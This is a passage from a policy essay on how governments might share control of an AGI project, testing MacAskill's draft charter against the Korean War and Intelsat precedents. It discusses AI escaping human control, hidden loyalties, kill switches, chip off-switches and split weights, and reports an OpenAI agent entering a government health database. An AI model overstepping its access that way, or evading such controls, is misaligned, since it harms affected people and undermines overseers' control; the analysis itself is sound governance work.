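This works only if each of the four can stop the others. If one state has most of the votes, the data centres and the soldiers guarding them, its leader may not need anyone else's help, and the risk returns to 20 per cent. A treaty therefore reduces the concentration of power only as far as the partners control something the project cannot run without. Forethought notes that the United States depends on its allies more for AGI than it did for satellites, which favours the partners, at least while the project needs new chips.

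The political prospects for the treaty in late 2026 are mixed. Germany, Japan and South Korea all endorsed the Kyoto Vision, according to IANS, so important suppliers will at least sign an American text on AI. But President Emmanuel Macron of France told the General Assembly that every region should develop its own computing power and models. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) reports that middle powers increasingly recognise the need to cooperate, and they may prefer to do so with one another. The treaty is the best of the three routes for the partners. Its main obstacle is that an American government would have to change its policy and give foreigners votes on a technology it has so far left to its own companies.

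### Endorsing a project already under way

In Korea, and again in Iraq in 2003, the Council endorsed forces that were already in the field. An AGI project could easily begin before it was endorsed, too. MacAskill and Hadshar expect that if a private company came close to building AGI, the government would step in, and they warn that the resulting project would be hasty and have no foreign partners. Allied governments might then endorse the project to get access to it.

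A group of governments could endorse one state's AGI project without a treaty conference. They could welcome the project in a declaration, agree to host some of its data centres and receive regular briefings in return. This is the most likely route because governments already do each of these things separately.

It would also give the partners the weakest terms. By the time they were asked to endorse the project, the leading state would have chosen the managers and written the rules for the AI's behaviour. The partners could still withhold chips and access to their markets, but they would probably negotiate one by one, and the leading state could offer the best access to the AI to whichever agreed first.

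Other governments have a reason to insist on something in return for their endorsement. On the day of the Council's 2026 meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had entered a government database of health statistics. A state that may suffer such harm can ask for prompt incident reports and a way to claim compensation before it endorses the project. Trump plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times. Giving allied governments seats on it would be an easy first concession, although a seat on a board that supervises voluntary standards would be worth much less than a vote.

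### A halt instead of a project

Some researchers think no government should build such a system yet, even with a mandate. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop AI from advancing towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every intellectual task. The institute studies the risk that such AI would escape human control.

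The agreement would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ computing operations and require approval for those above 10²². DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴, so the ban would cover runs smaller than those used for existing models. Nobody could keep more than 16 advanced AI chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. The coalition would also restrict research that made AI more capable, because better methods could get around a limit on computing.

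The best argument for a halt is that sharing control of a project does not help if nobody can control the AGI it builds. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction unacceptable. They also explain that a halt needs many countries, because an American pause might gain only six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a pause by both countries might gain a couple of years before someone else did.

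The United States and China would be the first members of the council running this plan, although nobody would command a superintelligence under it. Each could check the other, but smaller states would depend on decisions made by two governments, much as Korea's contributors depended on one. Scher and colleagues concede that the agreement creates some risk of authoritarian abuse, but they think the present race creates more. Pakistan raised a related concern at the UN, supporting slower AI development but warning that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping" (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*).

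Scher and colleagues admit that governments lack the political will for a halt. The AI companies have moved somewhat closer to the idea. In September 2026 Altman and Amodei agreed that development needed to slow down (ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026)). Amodei argued that spending an extra year or two on making AI reliably follow human intentions could greatly reduce the danger (PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026)). But the plan cannot work without the United States, and Trump told the General Assembly that the country would "encourage" the technology and "not rein it in".

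### A process led by the United Nations

A panel of experts under Jerome Glenn, who heads a research organisation called the Millennium Project, wants the General Assembly to take up AGI. Its members include Bengio and Lan Xue of China. Glenn, in *AGI Governance and the United Nations*, lists four requests:

- an observatory to track progress towards AGI and warn governments of dangers
- an international system to certify that AGI is secure and trustworthy
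- a UN framework convention on AGI, with shared objectives and rules for sharing the benefits
- a study of whether the UN should have an AGI agency

The case for this process is that every state would have a voice and no permanent member could veto the start. Governments could also begin with the observatory, which would require little of them. The General Assembly has already agreed to create a 40-member scientific panel and hold an annual dialogue on AI. In September 2026, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Türkiye called for a UN convention.

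Such a process would spread influence over the rules more widely than any project led by one state. It would do much less to spread control of the technology, because the Assembly can only make recommendations and the chips, models and engineers would stay where they are. A convention would bind only the states that joined it, so if the United States stayed out, the UN could certify other countries' AI but not the most powerful systems.

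### Shares that anyone can buy

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has proposed "open global investment", in which one or more companies build AGI and people and governments around the world can buy shares in them. The host government, probably the American one, would regulate the companies but promise not to seize them. Rival states could also invest, perhaps up to 20 per cent each.

Bostrom's best argument is that companies and property law already exist and have worked for a long time, while a new international body would be slow to set up and untested. Foreign shareholders would profit from AGI and so would have less reason to sabotage it. A purely American project would exclude about 96 per cent of the world's people from ownership. Bostrom estimates that even with today's unequal wealth, shareholding would distribute the gains somewhat more evenly than such a project would.

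Control would be shared less widely than profit. Bostrom's example includes founders' shares with a thousand votes each, and the richest 1 per cent of people own almost half of the world's wealth. The host government could also break its promise once AGI became decisive for its security. Bostrom suggests placing data centres in several countries, so that other governments could seize some of them in response. That would give investors a kind of leverage that the contributing states in Korea lacked, but a host that feared espionage would be reluctant to allow data centres abroad.

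### Several projects instead of one

Another alternative is to keep any single project from getting far ahead. A reader's comment on MacAskill and Hadshar's essay argues that global governance should be able to survive as many simultaneous failures as possible. If one of ten comparable projects fell under a dictator's control or lost control of its AI, the other nine could resist. If there were only one project, no comparable project could resist it after such a failure, however many governments had endorsed it.

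Competition also has dangers. A company that holds back a harmful product may lose the business to a rival, and developers in a race have less time for safety. Competition might not last, either. If AI began to speed up its own development, a lead of a few months could become permanent, and a worried government might merge its companies into one project anyway.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposes a way to keep the benefits of competition without the race. In its "Plan A", governments delay superintelligence until 2040, all AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. The plan also relies on "mutually assured compute destruction". The term is modelled on nuclear deterrence and presumably means that rival powers could destroy each other's AI computers. The plan would disperse power more than a treaty among allies would, but the leading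 companies would have to give up their secrets, and the United States and China would have to trust or verify each other's restraint for more than a decade.

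## Testing an AGI charter clause by clause

The most concrete charter for an AGI project led by one state is a January 2026 proposal that would give the United States 52 per cent of the votes. The philosopher William MacAskill wrote it for Forethought and attached a draft treaty in plain English. He calls it a work in progress and is sure that many details are wrong, but he made them specific so that others could criticize them.

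The project would have nine founding members. Five of them, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, form the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing group. The other four, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea, supply essential parts of the chip industry. The founders would hire one or more AI companies and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. Members would need the project's approval to train their own models with more than 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times the limit in Scher and colleagues' plan for a halt. Non-members that kept to the same rule would be "in good standing" and would get part of the profits, access to some of the AI and a promise that nobody would use it to violate their sovereignty. Other countries would lose all AI-related trade.

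This plan starts better than the Korean operation did. MacAskill wants the other democracies to form a coalition before they negotiate with Washington, whereas in 1950 governments offered their forces one at a time. Every founder would also sign the treaty, so none could later claim it had never consented. But the project would put pressure on countries that had not signed, and China could object to that throughout the project.

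MacAskill does not include Taiwan among the founders, to make it easier for China to join, although Taiwan makes most of the best chips. Taiwan could still invest under the name "Chinese Taipei". In 1950 a dispute over who represented China kept the Soviet Union away from the vote. In this plan a related dispute would deny the project's most important supplier a founder's rights.

### Who could outvote whom

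Votes in the project would follow equity, but only countries could vote. The United States would hold 52 per cent and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. Countries in good standing would get 10 per cent, half of it divided equally and half by population. The project would sell the last 23 per cent in stages to investors, including companies and individuals, to pay for successive training runs.

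The United States could pass an ordinary decision alone, and the other members could not pass one without it, because together they would hold at most 48 percent of the votes. They would have less say over money than members had in Intelsat, the model for MacAskill's proposal. The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) lists budgets and even the manager's pay among the decisions that needed other members' votes. MacAskill's list of major decisions leaves out the budget and the start of a new training run.

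His list does include the choice of company, the limits on how the AI may behave, the release of a model or its weights, a country's good standing, enforcement, and changes to the treaty. These decisions need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders.

If all 100 votes count, the United States needs 14.7 from other countries to reach two thirds. That is about 31 per cent of the votes it does not hold, almost exactly the share it needed in Intelsat in 1964 (12.5 out of 39.9). But the votes alone would not protect the other founders, because the United States could get those 14.7 votes from later investors and countries in good standing and outvote all eight of its original partners.

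The founders' real protection is the second requirement, that six of the nine must agree to a major decision. Any four can therefore block one. The Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea could do so together, and the Five Eyes countries would need one more founder to agree before they could pass anything. No contributing state in Korea had a comparable power to block decisions.

### Shares without votes

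MacAskill does not specify whether "two thirds" means two thirds of all the equity or of the equity that carries votes. The difference is large, because companies might buy much of the 23 per cent. It is also unclear whether countries in good standing would vote at all, since the draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members. If only voting shares count, the results are:

| Who votes | Total votes | American share | Votes the US needs from others for two thirds |
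|---|---|---|---|
| All countries, after countries buy the whole 23 | 100 | 52.0% | 14.7 |
| Founders and later investors, after countries buy the whole 23 | 90 | 57.8% | 8.0 |
| Founders and countries in good standing, after companies buy the whole 23 | 77 | 67.5% | None |
| Founders only | 67 | 77.6% | None |

In the third case, the United States has two thirds of the votes by itself, with 52 out of 77. It would keep at least two thirds until countries had bought more than one of the 23 percentage points. The project would start in this position, because it would have sold none of those shares on its first day. Its early decisions, such as which company to hire and whose instructions the AI should follow, may be its most important.

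The requirement for six founders would still stop the United States from acting alone. But MacAskill left it out of the treaty, along with several other safeguards:

| Term | MacAskill's proposal | His draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Major decisions | Two thirds of votes and two thirds of founders | Two thirds of votes |
| Kill switches for data centres | Leaders of every founder have access | Not mentioned |
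| Model weights | Encrypted and split among the founders | Not mentioned |
| Data centres | Half in the United States, the rest in other founding countries | Half in the United States, half in "a Founding Member country or countries" |

The omissions are probably oversights in an informal draft, but they would matter in a signed treaty. Under the draft, the United States could begin with enough votes to make every decision alone, including amending the treaty. Intelsat's rule avoids this problem by requiring a fixed number of votes beyond the largest member's, so that member needs its partners' consent however many shares carry no vote.

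### The task, the manager and the deadline

The treaty's purpose is to build "safe, secure and beneficial AGI", and MacAskill defines each word. A safe model has been tested extensively to minimize the risk of losing control of it, and cannot help anyone cause a catastrophe, such as an attack with a new biological weapon. Even a state cannot steal a secure model by cyberattack, and nobody can realistically make it unsafe. These criteria are much more precise than "restore peace and security in the area", but the treaty does not name anyone to decide whether a model meets them.

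The limit on the task is weaker than it looks, because MacAskill intends the project to continue from AGI to superintelligence and the treaty does not require a separate vote for that step. American officials treated the advance into North Korea as part of the task the Security Council had already set. A drafter who wants a real limit should end the mandate at AGI and require a new agreement to go further.

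MacAskill wants the rules for the AI's behaviour to keep it from being loyal to any single country or person, a safeguard with no equivalent in Korea. If engineers could do this reliably, the AI would refuse to help a president or a company seize power. The partners would need their own experts inside the training process to check for hidden loyalties, but the treaty gives them no right to send any.

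The treaty also has no rule for appointing a head of the project or dismissing the contractor, so the American majority would presumably decide both. Countries with more than 1 per cent of the investment would sit on the board of governors. The eight smaller founders would average 1.9 per cent each, but if their shares were proportional to the size of their economies, New Zealand's would probably be below 1 per cent.

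Nobody would have to report to the members, and people harmed by the project would have nowhere to bring a claim. Even in Resolution 84, the Security Council requested reports. To address the lack of reporting, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes a specialized internal audit and a separate team to estimate the probability of catastrophe at each stage of development. That team would be independent of the people managing the risks. The project would also plan for emergencies, including an attempt by insiders to seize power. These bodies would be more useful to the partners if the partners appointed some of their members.

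MacAskill's treaty improves on Resolution 84 most clearly by setting a deadline. The founders would have to agree on permanent terms within five years of building AGI, or in 2045 if that came sooner. But the treaty does not specify what happens if they fail. Intelsat's members aimed to have permanent terms in force by 1 January 1970 but took until February 1973. In the meantime, the old terms continued under a clause that kept them in effect until they were replaced. If MacAskill's treaty worked the same way, the United States could keep its majority by not agreeing to new terms. It could also use its votes to amend the deadline.

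Five years is a long time after AGI, so the founders would do better to negotiate permanent terms before the project trains its most powerful model, while it still needs their chips and money. They should also settle what happens when a member leaves. A government could quit Intelsat on three months' notice, and the remaining members took over its share of the votes. Under that rule, if all eight smaller founders left MacAskill's project in protest, the American share would rise from 52 to about 61 per cent.

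### Kill switches and split weights

The physical safeguards in MacAskill's proposal are meant to stop the United States from taking over the data centres once they have produced AGI. They would give the partners a way to stop the commanding state without persuading it, which Korea's contributors never had. MacAskill concedes that Washington might not accept the kill switches. He suggests a milder version in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy its own.

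The simplest kill switch is the power supply. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes cutting off a data centre's main and backup power. Outsiders could confirm the shutdown from the centre's electricity use or perhaps by thermal imaging. Japan could do this to a data centre on its own territory, but it could shut one down in Virginia only if American guards and engineers had left the switch connected.

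A switch inside the chips would be harder to disconnect. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes building thousands of tiny security circuits into each chip. Nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a shielded chip with no internet connection, so these circuits would instead stop the chip unless they kept receiving permission. Each circuit would work as follows:

1. It generates a random number and sends it to whoever authorizes the chip's use.
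2. The authorizer signs a licence that is valid only for that number.
3. The circuit checks the signature and adds to the chip's allowance of operations.
4. Each operation uses up some of the allowance, and at zero the circuit blocks a function that the chip needs.

Ten thousand such circuits would take up about 0.5 per cent of a leading AI chip. If several founders had to sign each licence, the project would stop when enough of them refused.

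Petrie designed the switch mainly to stop a well-funded private group from secretly unlocking stolen chips. The partners would be relying on it to stop a government from openly unlocking chips in its own buildings, which is much harder, especially if that government's companies also designed the chips. The switch might still give the partners some warning, since unlocking that many chips would take time and be difficult to hide.

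The technology is not ready either. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari 2026), a review of twenty ways to control AI hardware, rates built-in off-switches as needing research. It cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that such mechanisms would take eighteen months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. A new project could shorten the second stage by buying only new chips. A mechanism that requires several governments to approve a training run is further off. Ansari calls it speculative because nobody has built a prototype or worked out what should happen if a government fails to respond.

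A shutdown switch that any founder could use alone might be too powerful politically. Any of the nine governments could halt the whole project to win an unrelated argument, and a hacker who stole one government's access could halt it too. Requiring four founders to act together would reduce both risks and match the number that can block a major decision. A total shutdown is also a clumsy threat because it would disrupt everything else running on the same machines. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) proposes chips that slow down by degrees instead. Partners would probably be more willing to slow a project they had paid for than to destroy it.

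The weights need different protection, because a thief could run them on other computers. MacAskill suggests encrypting them and dividing access among the founders, perhaps by a method called Shamir's secret sharing. For nine founders, any six of whom can unlock the weights, the key *s* becomes the constant in a formula with five other random numbers:

f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

Each founder receives the value of f at a different point. Six values are enough to work out the formula and recover *s*, but five founders who pooled their values would learn nothing, because those values are consistent with every possible key.

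This would protect a model in storage. To use it, six founders would have to unlock it, and whoever ran the data centre could then copy the weights. The weights would also be exposed during training, before anyone had locked them. Specially protected chips would make copying harder. So would dividing the model between data centres in two countries, though that would slow it down. Even with perfect encryption, the engineers would keep what they had learned. With half the chips and the contractor's staff on its territory, the United States could train a new model, and its partners would have the key only to the old one.

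Locks that depend on cryptography face another problem, because the project might produce the best code-breaker in the world. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses do not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. Splitting a key by Shamir's method is safe from such discoveries, because five values contain no information about the key. The encryption of the weights and the signatures on chip licences lack this protection. Petrie recommends combining several kinds of security circuit, including some that use no cryptography.

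Placing half the data centres abroad is the most practical of these safeguards, because it requires no new technology and a host government can send police to the site. But the treaty's wording would defeat it, because the United States is a founding member and could lawfully host the second half too. Even with better wording, the eight partners would each host about 6 per cent of the computing power, against 50 per cent in the United States. If all eight acted together, they could halve the project but not end it.

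### When the host government changes the rules

In June 2026 the American government showed how quickly a host state can cut off its allies. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter placing export controls on its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the order blocked access for foreign governments, companies and individuals. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the company responded by shutting off access for every customer late the same day.

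The controls lasted about three weeks. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the Commerce Department dropped them on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) warned that, until Congress acted, the government could suspend other leading products just as suddenly. Stanciuc (2026), in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*, reports that in July the US government was still deciding which NATO allies could use the AI models most capable of cyberattacks. Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, argues that the episode made Europe keener to have its own AI.

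That order would have treated eight of MacAskill's nine founders as foreigners. A kill switch would not have helped them, because they would have wanted the AI turned back on. The treaty makes the organisation the owner of its models but does not exempt it from the host country's export laws. The treaty should include that exemption, and Congress would have to write it into domestic law.

Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) offers a more robust solution for an American-led project, which could transfer a trained model to a licensed body in each partner country to provide access there. Washington could not then switch off a copy in Berlin by sending a letter. But each copy would give thieves another target, and a country with its own copy could misuse it without anyone else's agreement. A sensible compromise would give partners local copies of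 models already in wide use and keep the newest model locked until six founders agreed to release it.

### Which wartime restraints would survive

Fear of war with the Soviet Union was the most important restraint on American leaders in Korea from 1950 to 1953, and it restrained them even when no ally had complained. A state with a large enough lead in AI might have no rival to fear. *AGI and World Government* (MacAskill and Hadshar, Forethought, 2026) suggests that a project with superintelligence might quickly automate almost the whole economy and disarm other military powers without bloodshed.

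AGI would also reduce dependence on other people's labour. The United States could have fought without the smaller contributors but not without South Korea's army, and that dependence helped South Korea's president win a defence treaty. A project with AGI would no longer need foreign researchers, and a government might eventually need fewer of its own officials and soldiers, who can stop an illegal order by refusing to obey it.

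An AGI project might move too fast for its partners to consult each other. In November 1950 five allied governments had several days to object to sending aircraft into China. If AI could do months of research in days, the project might pass several dangerous stages between two board meetings, and Intelsat's sixty-day wait on some decisions would be far too long. A treaty can deal with this by making the project wait at agreed stages, but only if the partners can tell when it has reached one.

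Mistakes in Korea did serious harm but were mostly reversible. The Chinese army undid the advance into the North within weeks, and Truman replaced his commander in a day. But nobody can recall an AGI's weights once they have spread around the world, and a government that used AGI to escape its partners' control might never have to accept that control again.

These differences depend on AI improving very fast after it reaches human level. If progress is slower, an AGI project would resemble Intelsat more than a world government. It would need customers, suppliers and new investment for decades, and its partners could bargain over each of them.

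### Chips, sabotage and rival models

The United States cannot yet make the best AI chips without its allies, which would give them leverage that the contributors in Korea lacked. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the chips, and Taiwan's TSMC prints most of them. Controls on these machines already exist, unlike kill switches inside chips, and Ansari rates them as usable now.

Allies would have to use this leverage before the project succeeds. A ban on new machines would slow the project's growth but would not turn off chips it already had. Forethought notes that American dependence could end once the United States owned enough chips to build AGI or developed its own chip industry.

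MacAskill's plan would have the allies give up some of this leverage when they join. He lists guaranteed chip supplies among the benefits that would persuade Washington to take part, and suggests that suppliers might promise the most advanced chips to the project alone. A partner would trade its present ability to withhold chips for votes in an organisation that the United States might learn to ignore. That could still be a good deal if partners delivered the chips in stages and made each delivery conditional on the treaty's safeguards being in place.

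Countries outside the project could threaten to sabotage its data centres, which are large, need a lot of electricity and are hard to hide. MacAskill mentions cyberattacks and even missile strikes as threats that might persuade Washington to share control. Forethought also suggests that such threats could get other countries access to the model weights. But a threat to attack American territory is dangerous to make and hard to believe, and AGI might improve the defences before anyone carried it out. The possibility of sabotage gives the United States a reason to prefer an agreement, but a drafter should not rely on it as a safeguard.

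Rivals with comparable models would be a better check. As methods improve, developers can reach the same performance with fewer chips, and Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained small models on computers spread across continents. A project that expected a monopoly might find Chinese or private competitors close behind it, and they could restrain it much as the Soviet Union restrained the United States in Korea. But MacAskill wants a monopoly for a good reason, which is to give the project time to slow down at dangerous points. The partners would depend more on the plan's internal safeguards as it succeeded in removing rivals.

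The counterargument is therefore strong for the years before AGI and much weaker afterwards. Korea is a useful guide to the first period, when the leading state still wants things its partners can refuse to give. It gives little reason for confidence about the second, and most of the safeguards have to be working before AGI arrives.

### A checklist for drafters

Each item below answers a failure in Korea or in a later case.

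1. Sign before the project starts. In 1950 American forces were already fighting when the Council voted, so it had little power to set terms.
2. Require votes beyond those of the largest member for every major decision, and count budgets and new training runs as major. Korea's contributors had no vote on entering the North.
3. Define the task by capability, and require a new agreement to go from AGI to superintelligence. The phrase "in the area" helped to justify an advance to the Chinese border, and Britain cited a mandate about Kuwait to defend invading Iraq twelve years later.
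4. Let the partners dismiss the head of the project and the contractor. They feared MacArthur but could not remove him.
5. List the decisions that need prior consultation, set deadlines in hours or days, and make the project wait for the answer. Washington bombed the Yalu power stations in 1952 without telling Britain.
6. Give the partners their own auditors, with access to training and a duty to report before each new stage. The Council received hundreds of communiqués from Korea and could do almost nothing with them.
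7. Set up a claims commission in the treaty, with money already in its account. A Soviet veto blocked the commission that would have assessed damage to a Chinese airfield, and Korean refugees had no UN body to turn to.
8. Deliver money and chips in instalments that stop if the project breaks its terms. Other governments paid most of the American costs of the Gulf War without gaining any share of command.
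9. Put kill switches, split weights and foreign data centres in the treaty itself, and test them before training begins. American promises to consult Britain over the atomic bomb stayed out of the written record because Truman refused to sign one.
10. Protect the partners' access from the host state's export laws, and give them local copies of older models. Washington cut off foreign users in June 2026 with a letter, and Israel has kept the Gaza force waiting because it controls the way in.
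11. Make the mandate expire on a date that no single state can postpone, and have the project stop training larger models if the members have not agreed on new terms by then. The United Nations Command has lasted since 1950 partly because the United States can veto its abolition.
12. Name who takes over the data centres, the weights and any public duties when the mandate ends. In 1975 both sides in the General Assembly wanted to dissolve the Command, but they could not agree on who would look after the armistice.
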